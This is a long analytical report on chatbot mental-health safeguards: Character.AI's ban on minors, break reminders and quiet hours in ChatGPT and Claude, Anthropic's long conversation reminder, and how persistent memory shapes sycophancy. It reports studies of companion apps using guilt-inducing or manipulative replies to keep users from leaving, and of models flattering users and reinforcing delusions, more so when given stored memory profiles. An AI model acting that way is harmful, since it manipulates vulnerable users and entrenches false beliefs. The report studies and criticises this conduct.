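In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the distress. They compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or ended a companion chatbot, including Character.AI's limit and ban. For 19 cases with enough data, they used software to score the language of about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. They compared the trends with those on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the changes shouldn't have affected.

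After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The odds that a post expressed stress rose by about 6%, then declined at a rate that would cancel the increase in roughly two weeks, though that rate is also uncertain.

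The study gives no separate estimate for the Character.AI ban. The researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented backlash, except when users had lost the companion completely, so their cases probably look worse than average. The software may also have misclassified some posts, because people discussing the deaths that led to the ban use many of the same words as people who are in danger themselves.

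The immediate rise in loneliness was larger when changes came without practical help, such as a way to export conversations or links to mental-health support. Poor advance communication made no clear difference to that initial rise. This suggests companies should focus more on the help they offer afterwards than on the length of the warning, but 19 cases are too few to be confident.

All these Reddit studies miss teenagers who closed the app without much concern and never posted about it, as well as children who are not on Reddit. Namvarpour and colleagues inferred age from the text, and their software missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts in a test. Of the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected, 63% were empty, deleted or removed. Blake and colleagues' Discord sample includes many teenagers, but only those keen enough to join the company's own server. Bryant (2025), in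 *More than a Chatbot*, reports the views of a youth advisory council whose members predicted grief, confusion and anger, but that was before the ban took effect.

Distress alone also doesn't show that a ban was a mistake, because people can miss something that was bad for them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, though it warns of greater danger in rare cases, such as users with delusional attachments. Whether the distress passes is more important, and a study that ends after 14 days can't show that.

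### Whether the ban reduced harm

If the age checks worked, the ban removed nearly all the harm that open-ended chat was doing to minors on Character.AI, but even a modest shift to more dangerous apps could have cancelled that gain. If an unfiltered app is five times as dangerous as Character.AI, the gain disappears once a fifth of the use has moved there. Nobody has measured how dangerous the small apps are, but a high figure is plausible because they lack model safeguards and real age checks. The net effect would be worse if the most attached teenagers were the ones who moved.

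But people may spend less time on a replacement. Luong told the Bureau that the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, compared with 75 on Character.AI. If every displaced teenager switched and followed these averages, only 40% of their time on Character.AI would have moved to the new app. Each hour there would have to be two and a half times as dangerous to cancel the benefit of the time they no longer spent chatting. These averages describe different groups of people, though, and the heaviest 1% of OpenCharacter users spent three to four hours a day on it. Some teenagers may also have moved to a mainstream chatbot with better safeguards than Character.AI's, which could have made them safer.

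Many minors may have stopped rather than switched to another service. As with barriers on bridges, attachment to the original may have limited switching. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study wanted a familiar character back with the same wording, emojis and excited punctuation, which a copy on another service might not reproduce. Someone who used the app only to pass the time would have even less reason to look for a new one. People who stopped would be almost invisible on Reddit, where teenagers asking for alternatives are easy to find.

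Cristina López G, a former analyst who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, is more pessimistic. "You don't eliminate demand," she told the Bureau. She has seen users teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards, which would be hard to prevent even with a law covering every company. But demand can shrink without disappearing, and her observation doesn't establish how many of the two million wanted a chatbot badly enough to build one.

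Because 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds kept it, comparing the two groups could help show whether the ban reduced minors' chatbot use or moved it to other chatbots. With consent, researchers could have measured the time each group spent on every chatbot on their phones before and after November 2025. If the younger group's total chatbot time fell by almost as much as its time on Character.AI, most of the use stopped, but if the total hardly changed, most of it moved. Surveys of both groups' sleep and mood, and records of their emergency hospital visits, would help show whether the ban did any good overall.

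That comparison would be less informative about 13-year-olds, who may be more vulnerable and less able to pay for a replacement. Researchers would also need Character.AI to disclose how many minors its model missed, since teenagers who kept their access would make any benefit look smaller. To estimate the danger of the replacements, researchers could send the same test conversations to Character.AI and to the apps that recruited its users. Some of the phone data may still exist in commercial panels that track app use, but people's memories of what they did in late 2025 are already fading.

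## Reminders and pauses in ChatGPT, Claude and phone apps

Users can dismiss a reminder and continue the conversation, so they have little reason to switch to another chatbot, as some teenagers did when Character.AI cut them off. In the formula for harm averted, s is therefore close to zero and the benefit is roughly r, the share of harm that the reminder removes on the service. No chatbot company seems to have published anything that would let outsiders estimate r. The closest evidence, from phone apps, suggests that prompts do very little when companies add them by default and much more when users ask for them.

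A company can also direct reminders at the model by adding instructions to the conversation. These reminders have worked well in simulations, but some users of Anthropic's Claude noticed one and hated it.

### Break prompts in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began showing break prompts on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows one, a pop-up with a note that the user has been chatting a while, the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't say how long a session must run before the prompt appears. It later listed the prompts among its changes to support people in distress, along with wider access to crisis lines and the use of safer models for sensitive conversations.

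Tapping "Keep chatting" dismisses the prompt. The other button could show OpenAI how many people like being asked, which is different from how many stop chatting. The company said it would keep adjusting the prompts so that they "feel natural and helpful". That aim may conflict with getting people to leave, since people probably barely notice the interruptions that feel most natural.

The same post says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who took every suggested break but came back to the same delusion each morning would count as a success by the second measure. Allan Brooks returned day after day for three weeks during his delusional spiral, a few months before OpenAI introduced the prompts.

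OpenAI could measure the effect of the prompts by withholding them from a random sample of users, then comparing how long each group kept chatting that night and how soon they came back. It may well have done this, since software companies routinely run such tests, but it has published no result.

### The version for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that switches on when users give an age from 13 to 17 or the company's software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI had already promised teenagers more frequent break reminders. In the new mode, the reminder comes after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, a CNN story carried by NBC Palm Springs.

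This rule catches heavy use better than a limit on each session because starting a new conversation doesn't reset the clock, but it still misses people who spread out their use. A teenager who chatted for 29 minutes of every hour would reach only 87 minutes in any three hours, so they could chat for nearly eight of their 16 waking hours without seeing the reminder. Character.AI's daily limit would have stopped the same teenager after two hours of chatting. Few people are that regular, but someone who checks in often throughout the day comes closer to this pattern than someone with one long evening session.

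The reminder only encourages a break, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says only that reminders "may encourage breaks". Quiet hours are much stricter because a teenager can't use ChatGPT at all during them. They predate the teen version and were among the parental controls OpenAI announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

By the definitions used for chatbot limits, quiet hours are closer to a cap than to friction. They could protect sleep in a way that a dismissible prompt at 2 a.m. could not. But OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that they are off by default and that a parent must first link an account with the teenager's. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent gets a notification if the teenager does. The notification may be the main deterrent to unlinking, since the teenager would have to expect a conversation with the parent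 about it.

Parents can set quiet hours only if they link an account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky doubt that many families will benefit, because parents have mostly ignored or misunderstood similar controls on social media. Writing for Common Sense Media, a group that assesses children's technology, they also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in.

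In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to "measure and publish what we are learning". It has begun publishing tests of how its models answer teenagers on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. These tests can show whether a reply is suitable for a 14-year-old, but not whether a 14-year-old goes to bed after seeing the break reminder, and OpenAI has released no figures on that.

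### Claude's optional reminders

Anthropic lets users override Claude's break reminders and quiet hours, and its *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that "Neither is a hard lock". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date both features to 9 July 2026, less than eight months after it introduced the compaction that lets most conversations continue indefinitely. Users choose how much time with Claude in a day should pass before a reminder, which they can then snooze or dismiss. Claude's quiet hours work differently from ChatGPT's. Users who open Claude at a time they had set aside for something else see a message saying so and can click "Continue".

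Anthropic has published no data on the effect of these reminders either, and it may have had trouble measuring one. Its head of wellbeing policy, Ryn Linthicum, told Engadget (*How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*) that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the dashboard that accompanies the reminders. Without earlier records, it would be hard to tell whether people who set a reminder cut down their time on Claude. Comparing them with people who didn't set one would be misleading, because those who ask for reminders probably want to cut down already.

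| Measure | Who switches it on | When it takes effect | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break prompt | OpenAI | In long sessions, at an undisclosed point | Yes |
| ChatGPT teen reminder | OpenAI | After 90 minutes' use within three hours | Yes |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | A parent with a linked account | At scheduled times | No, while the accounts stay linked |
| Claude break reminder | The user | After a chosen amount of use in a day | Yes |
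| Claude quiet hours | The user | On opening Claude at scheduled times | Yes |

Some legislatures now require chatbots to show reminders too, which makes the lack of outcome data more awkward.

### What happened on TikTok and with one sec

TikTok has a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who can continue past it by entering a passcode. Internal company figures disclosed in litigation reportedly showed that the limit cut daily use by about a minute and a half, which is about 1% for someone who spends two hours a day on an app. This result is discouraging for the weaker prompts in chatbots, because tapping "Keep chatting" takes less effort than typing a passcode.

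A useful effect on a few people could still produce an average that small. If one teenager in 20 stopped half an hour earlier and the other 19 ignored the prompt, the average would also fall by a minute and a half. As a safety measure, the prompt would be worth having if it mostly reached teenagers who were losing sleep, but nearly worthless if it mostly reached those who were about to stop anyway.

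The app one sec produced a far larger effect. People install it themselves and choose the apps they want to use less. When they try to open one of those apps, one sec makes them wait a few seconds, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning and colleagues studied the app's users in 2023 and found that they turned back on a substantial share of their attempts and tried to open the apps less often over the following weeks.

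The most obvious difference between the two results is that everyone who uses one sec had already decided to cut down, while most teenagers who see TikTok's prompt have not. The delay helps one sec's users keep to a decision they made at a calmer moment, so the result can't be applied to people who never asked for a delay. People also tend to install such an app when their use is at its worst, so some of the later decline would probably have happened without it.

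The interruptions also come at different moments. The one sec delay comes before the person has seen anything, when they may be opening the app mostly out of habit. TikTok's interruption comes after an hour, when the person is absorbed and the next video is ready. A break prompt in a long chat has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because the user may be waiting for an answer to something they have just confided.

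One sec also intervenes much more often. Someone who opens an app 20 times a day sees the delay 20 times, while TikTok's limit takes effect once. The results are in different units, since TikTok's figure is minutes of use and Grüning and colleagues counted attempts to open an app. A person who opens an app half as often but stays twice as long each time spends the same total time on it.

ChatGPT's break prompts resemble TikTok's on all these points, since OpenAI switches them on for everyone and shows them late in a session. Claude's quiet hours are closer to the app one sec, because users choose them and see them when they open the app. They should work better for someone who keeps trying and failing to stop chatting after midnight. Some of the teenagers who wrote about their attachment to Character.AI seemed to have that problem.

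Someone in a delusional spiral who is as convinced as Brooks was usually has no reason to set a break reminder and good reason to dismiss one. A reminder might still reach such a person on the first night, before the belief has taken hold. Companies could also ask all new users to choose a nightly stopping time when they open an account, so that a later interruption would carry out the user's own earlier wish. This is the main strength of the app one sec, though people who pick a time because a sign-up screen asks them to are less committed than people who go looking for a tool.

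### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

When a reminder works, the user often says goodbye, and a companion chatbot replies. Julian De Freitas studied replies to farewells in the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and found that 37.4% were manipulative. Some were meant to make the user feel guilty, while others implied that the user would miss something by leaving or could not leave.

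In a follow-up study, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports. That is the largest effect among the tactics, and the number of extra messages can still be small. If people who get a plain farewell send one more message in every ten conversations, 14 times as many would be an average of 1.4 messages per conversation. But even one reply restarts the exchange, and the user then has to decide again to leave.

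This makes it hard to judge a break reminder separately from the replies around it. If a pop-up suggests stopping and a character then pleads with the user to stay, the user could end up feeling worse than with no pop-up at all. The plea has the advantage of coming from a character the user may love, and it can refer to what they have just been talking about, whereas the reminder is generic and comes from a company.

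The developers who spoke to the Bureau had commercial reasons to keep people talking. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said that every incentive pushes developers towards designs that take up more of people's time. Sam Geisler, a lawyer who works on chatbot cases, told the Bureau that basic safeguards should include break prompts, session limits and immediate escalation of suicidal messages. He said "you shouldn't be able to have a 24-hour chat" and plainly didn't expect prompts to be enough.

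A company can instruct its model how to respond when a user wants to leave. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not to ask them to stay or try to draw out another message. This requires no effort from the user and applies to everyone who tries to leave, including people who would never set a reminder. It is unclear how reliably Claude follows the instruction after several hundred messages. Similar doubts led Anthropic to write a reminder for the model.

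### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

Claude's system prompt is the set of standing instructions that Anthropic places before the user's first message. Because these instructions may have less influence as the conversation grows, Anthropic's software adds a block of text called the long conversation reminder to the end of a user's message. This placement makes sense because Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly predicts how the model replies.

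Fitzgerald quotes several of its instructions in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Claude was not to open a reply by calling a question or idea good, fascinating or profound. It was to assess theories critically, point out errors or missing evidence, and give honest feedback even when the user would not welcome it. If it noticed possible signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or loss of contact with reality, it was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

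These instructions are a sensible response to delusional spirals. A model that followed them should have answered Brooks's requests for a reality check very differently. But conversation length triggered the reminder, and most long conversations aren't spirals. Fitzgerald complains that it appeared during ordinary collaborative work, including while he was drafting his article about it.

Fitzgerald also objects that users could read the reminder in the display of Claude's reasoning, where they discovered that the model had instructions to look for symptoms of mental illness in them. Some began to doubt themselves. He adds that Claude changed partway through conversations from an enthusiastic partner to a cold critic. He quotes a user who said that every long enough conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

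Fitzgerald calls the harm "documented", but his evidence is a handful of user reports, with no count of how many people saw the reminder and didn't mind. His theory of working with AI also depends on long exchanges of feedback, so he was bound to see the reminder often. He wants safety instructions to be invisible, but he also wants users to be told clearly about any change in behaviour and given a chance to refuse it. Hiding the text would have spared people the insult, but they would still have noticed the change of tone and had no explanation for it.

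The complaint about tone matters more for safety, because someone who trusts a chatbot and suddenly finds it hostile may leave for one that still agrees with them. In the experiment with Lee, the fictional man who came to think reality was a simulation, the safer models softened the change by taking responsibility for what the chatbot had said before.

Anthropic has kept the reminder. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) marks the changes in the 18 January version of the system prompt, which include a reworded description of the reminder. In the new wording, the reminder "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations", and Claude should act on it if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. The description in the November prompt for Claude Opus 5 is much the same.

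The instruction about mania and psychosis is now also in the system prompt, in nearly the words that Fitzgerald quotes. Claude therefore has it from the first message, rather than only once a conversation gets long. Both versions add that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality, which answers part of the complaint about treating users as patients.

The November version goes further by telling Claude to raise any concerns about someone's mental health kindly, without "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior". This may prevent the arguments about the reminder that users disliked, but it might also rule out the kind of apology the safer models gave Lee. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches.

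It isn't clear how much of the original text remains in the reminder. Anthropic's published prompts state the reminder's purpose but not its wording, and Willison has found other blocks of Claude's instructions missing from the published version. Anthropic hasn't published a test of whether the reminder makes Claude safer in long conversations, so the public record consists of its stated purpose and the complaints.

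### Experiments with corrective prompts

Two experiments from 2026 test the general idea on simulated users. In the smaller one, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine fictional personas and ran each through a 12-turn conversation three times, once per condition, making 27 conversations. The chatbot received either periodic grounding (a corrective prompt repeated during the conversation), a single instruction to take on a safety-minded persona, or neither. Two OpenAI models then rated each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot had endorsed unsupported beliefs.

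Conversations with periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower, about a tenth of the scale, than those with no intervention (uncertainty interval 0.32 to 0.73). At least eight of the nine personas scored lower with grounding, since the statistical test could not otherwise have given p = 0.0078.

Repeating the prompt showed no advantage over the single instruction. The difference was 0.03 points, and the margin of error rules out a benefit of more than about 0.2. This is some evidence against the theory that models need periodic reminders because their first instructions wear off. But 12 turns may be too few for that to happen. The drift that Moore and colleagues measured built up over hundreds of messages, and repetition ought to matter in a conversation of that length.

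Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's replies still contained clues about which conversations had corrective prompts, even though they removed the prompts before the judges rated them. A simple program identified the right version from the chatbot's text alone in 15 of the 27 cases (55.6%), when guessing would give nine. The judges may therefore have rewarded a cautious style as well as better substance. The personas are also invented, and no human rated the outcome.

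*AI Psychosis*, the March 2026 study of delusion-related language, is much larger and uses a different kind of reminder. The researchers built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who wrote often on Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. They gave a small OpenAI model five posts from each person and had it imitate their author in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models. A separate program scored every message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled writing from those forums.

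Without any intervention, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn. It fell slightly in simulated users based on people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. When the researchers repeated the first set of conversations but gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message at every turn, the score fell by nearly 0.02 a turn. Over ten turns, that is a fall of about 0.2 instead of a rise of about 0.2. The direction was the same for all three models and in conversations of 20 and 50 turns.

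Part of this effect may come from how the study measures it. The same program supplies the warning and judges the outcome, so a chatbot that steers the conversation towards neutral subjects will lower the score whether or not the belief has changed. The simulated user is also a language model, and language models follow a change of subject more readily than a person with a fixed idea would. Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether the delusional language was decreasing. Their judgments matched whether the intervention was present 88% of the time. This confirms a real change in the text, but testing for a change in belief would require real people.

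The study compares the score with no intervention, so it can't separate the benefit of the score from that of prompting the chatbot to be careful. The pilot by Liu and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that a general instruction could produce much of the benefit. A third version of the experiment, with a fixed warning at every turn regardless of what the user had written, would show how much the score adds.

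If the score does matter, it would address Fitzgerald's complaint that Claude's reminder appeared regardless of what people were talking about. A reminder triggered by signs of delusion would leave most long coding sessions alone, but it would still go off wrongly very often. In tests on Reddit posts, the scoring program caught 88% of the delusion-related ones and wrongly flagged a few percent of the others. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, as OpenAI estimates, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every real case caught.

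That many false alarms might be tolerable if each one only made the reply slightly more careful. If each one also triggered a visible warning or a forced break, the service would interrupt about 50 people for every one it meant to reach.

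## Limiting what a chatbot remembers

A break or a cap ends one conversation, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information about the user into the next one. If that information includes a false belief, or a romance with the chatbot, the new session may start close to where the old one stopped. In one experiment, a short profile of the user made some models far more agreeable than two weeks of conversation did. But deleting the profile could cause a chatbot to miss that someone is in danger, because the only signs may be in earlier conversations.

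### How memories reach a new conversation

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) divides persistent memory into three steps called extraction, retrieval and formatting. A model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user. When the user starts another conversation, the software selects the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context as text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) describes a simpler arrangement, common in current chatbots, in which the software puts every note into the system prompt.

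The notes are therefore in the model's context before the user's first message, alongside the company's own instructions but without the conversation they came from. Someone who has spent three weeks on an imaginary breakthrough could open a new chat with "good morning", and the context would already describe them as a mathematician with a major discovery.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. When it launched in April 2024, it saved individual facts, usually after a cue such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". A year later it began to draw on past chats without being asked. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that reads many conversations in the background and writes a profile of the user, which it revises as circumstances change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as continuous prose, sorted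 into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

### Why a session cap may do little

A conversation cap doesn't stop the software from saving notes for later chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an AI agent accepts a user's claim, writes it down, and relies on the note in a later chat where it can't see the original conversation. The model could have questioned the claim and the user's reasons for it in the first chat, but in the later one it treats the claim as background information.

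A session cap like Bing's helps only if a fresh conversation is safer than continuing the old one. Persistent memory carries parts of the old conversation into the new one, which moves k, the relative danger of the substitute in the formula for harm averted, back towards 1.

Some people affected by delusional spirals blame the chatbot's memory. Harrison Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes two men whose wives came to believe in spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. The men compared dates and found that both marriages had begun to break down after the memory update of 10 April 2025. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur who was obsessed with ChatGPT for about six months, had told it about his childhood in an abusive religious community. The chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. Its long-term memory was the only explanation he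 could find for its hold over him.

These accounts can't isolate the effect of memory, because other things also changed that spring. Later in April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company soon had to tone it down. People looking back on a crisis may also settle on a memorable date. Researchers can test the effect of memory in an experiment by keeping the model constant and changing only what it remembers.

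### A short profile and a long conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, run at MIT and Penn State. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would. Each had one continuous conversation with OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and sent it 90 messages on average.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. In each selected post, forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

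Each model gave advice with no context, with a student's own conversation, and with a memory profile that software had condensed from that conversation. Each model also gave advice with unrelated conversations of the same length, about factual questions and writing tasks. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without context, then the change in percentage points under each other condition.

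| Model | No context | Unrelated text | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No rise reported | No significant change | No significant change |

For Claude Sonnet 4, clearing two weeks of conversation would have removed an effect of about two points, but leaving a profile in place would have kept the rate about 33 points above its starting level. A turn cap that leaves memory on could therefore remove only the smaller effect. The experiment didn't test a profile and a conversation together, although users of commercial chatbots normally have both.

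The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the raw conversation didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. If they are right, a company could make its chatbot less sycophantic by rewording the instruction, without deleting any stored information.

Unrelated text that contained nothing about the user raised sycophancy in three models. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. That fits the finding that earlier messages can worsen replies within a single conversation, and it means that removing personal details alone won't always help. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish, and the researchers had to discard 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated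 ones.

GPT 5.1's results show that memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable, at least with this kind of profile. But even without any context, GPT 5.1 found no fault with the user in 41% of replies, and no memory limit can bring the rate below that.

### Agreeing with users and adopting their outlook

A chatbot can adopt a user's worldview without praising the user or endorsing anything they say. If a conservative user asks it to explain a tax policy, for example, it might pick one that conservatives like. Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy, to distinguish it from the agreement sycophancy in the advice experiment. In a delusional spiral, a chatbot would be doing the same thing if it answered a practical question about contacting a security agency as though the user's supposed discovery were real.

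The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini propose a policy on each of ten political subjects, with and without a student's conversation. The students rated how close each answer came to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, adding the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its answers moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing.

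Models therefore needed information about a person to adopt their outlook, whereas some models agreed more when given any text at all. Deleting a stored profile should do more to stop a model from adopting the person's outlook than to reduce its agreement. The size of the benefit is unknown because the political test used only conversations, not profiles. A profile that states someone's convictions outright might have a larger effect than 90 messages about coursework and recipes.

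### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested what happens when the stored information concerns the question the user asks later. They wrote short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a principle that would justify an immoral act. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or only the notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context but wrongly, in agreement with the user's stated view, when given the conversation or notes.

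GPT-5.2 gave in to the user on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full conversation. When it had notes from a system called Mem0 instead, it gave in on 41.2%, and with notes from the other two systems it gave in on 34.3% and 18.1%. The Mem0 notes averaged only 47 tokens, or perhaps two sentences. On the science questions the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%, probably because the model had firm knowledge to counter the user's claim.

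The notes did so much damage because extraction tended to keep the user's belief and drop the chatbot's correction. When the researchers made the chatbot in the first conversation critical instead of supportive, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. A person in a spiral rarely makes that admission, so a chatbot could push back in every conversation and still start the next one with a note that records only the belief.

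This experiment also bears on whether the instruction or the information caused the sycophancy in the study by Jain and colleagues. Bensal and colleagues separately varied the notes and the wording around them, and found that both raised sycophancy, the notes somewhat more. Keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation in the notes, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

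Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief might sway the answer. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made similar models fail, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. They also found that models that misused memories less were not consistently worse at using helpful ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories. Companies may therefore be able to make a chatbot less flattering without giving up useful memory.

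### What forgetting would miss

The strongest argument against memory limits is that danger can build up over weeks. Suppose a user says on the 3rd of the month that they can't see a future, asks on the 12th how to close a bank account, and asks on the 20th who might take in an elderly dog. Both questions are harmless on their own. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations would suggest dog charities without recognizing a possible suicide risk.

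Heavy users are especially likely to scatter signs in this way. The heaviest user in the logs of harmful conversations spread their messages over hundreds of chats, many of them short. A session cap with no memory would split such a history even further.

An assistant that remembers a user's crisis may still respond to it poorly. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. In most runs, the simulated user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Over 14,256 simulations, the assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often failed to follow up or help plan a next step. It also recommended things before the user was ready, most often when recovery had stalled. The study tested only one open model.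 Because that model always had memory, the study doesn't show whether forgetting would have been worse.

An assistant that relies on old notes can miss a new danger. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for memory failures, includes a user with a record of anxiety who now sleeps very little, doesn't feel tired and has bursts of rapid talking. Those are possible signs of mania, but an assistant that relies on the old label may treat them as more anxiety. Another test concerns an assistant that recalls its earlier reassurance and uses it to play down worsening symptoms. A memory system meant for safety therefore has to keep a record of what the person said and did, and its designers should be cautious about letting it store the chatbot's own conclusions.

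### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI tried to build such a memory in May 2026. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which it hasn't specified. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should stay relevant. In the example of the dog, a note from the 3rd might lead ChatGPT to ask how the user is before it lists the charities.

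OpenAI tested the updates with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on deliberately difficult conversations. It reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others, but gives no starting rate for either. If the 39% is a relative increase, a model that had responded safely 50% of the time would now do so about 70% of the time, while one that had started at 70% would now be at about 97%.

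The company also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the lowest score is 1, the accuracy average could mean most notes contain a small slip, or that one in six is entirely false and the rest are perfect. A small slip may not matter, but a false record of suicidal thoughts could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious for as long as the note lasts.

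To check for side effects, OpenAI compared replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which ones users preferred. This result is reassuring for most people but less informative about those most likely to have a summary, such as someone who had a terrible night two weeks ago and now wants help with a job application. The premature advice that Min and colleagues observed is the sort of fault that would appear in these users' chats.

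The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI doesn't mention delusions or mania. Allan Brooks might have talked about his discovery for three weeks without triggering a summary. Extending the summaries to delusions would be harder, because a summary saying that someone believes they have broken the internet's encryption could reinforce the belief, as the notes in Bensal and colleagues' experiment did. The summary would have to record that the belief is doubtful and that the person has stopped sleeping.

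### Four ways to design memory

| Design | Route to harm it closes | Protection it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Beliefs and attachments carrying over by themselves | All warning signs from earlier conversations |
| Memory the user can edit | Carry-over that the user notices and wants to stop | Any warning signs the user deletes |
| Safety-only memory | Most carry-over of beliefs, flattery and relationship | Helpful background, such as who the user can call |
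| Automatic deletion | Carry-over of things the user no longer mentions | Signs older than the deletion period |

The closest ChatGPT option to having no memory is a temporary chat with personalisation off, which users must choose before their first message. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that limited safety information from earlier conversations may still apply. The option suits someone who wants a second opinion from a model that doesn't know them. Someone attached to a companion chatbot has little reason to pick it. Namvarpour and colleagues note that users can experience forgotten details as a break in a relationship, and they favour memory that users control.

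Editing a chatbot's memory can take more work than users expect. Claude's users can see exactly what it remembers, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that its summary page may leave things out, that "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source, and that a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a belief completely, a user may have to delete the memory, the chat and any file that mentions it. People who still hold the belief won't try. Editing is more useful to someone who has begun to doubt the belief, and the experiment with retractions suggests that they should write down that they were wrong as well as delete the old note.

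Turning off ChatGPT's memory gives users something close to the safety-only design, because the safety summaries stay on. In theory, this design is the best compromise of the four, since it separates information that worsens a spiral from information that reveals a crisis. But users have to accept a record that the ordinary memory controls don't govern. Nobody has published a comparison of people who turn ChatGPT's memory off with people who leave it on.

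A service could go further and keep the history from the chatbot entirely. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, gave a reviewing model summaries of earlier sessions while it judged whether the current session needed flagging. The model that writes the replies would not need those summaries, so it could start fresh each time while a second model checked for patterns across sessions.

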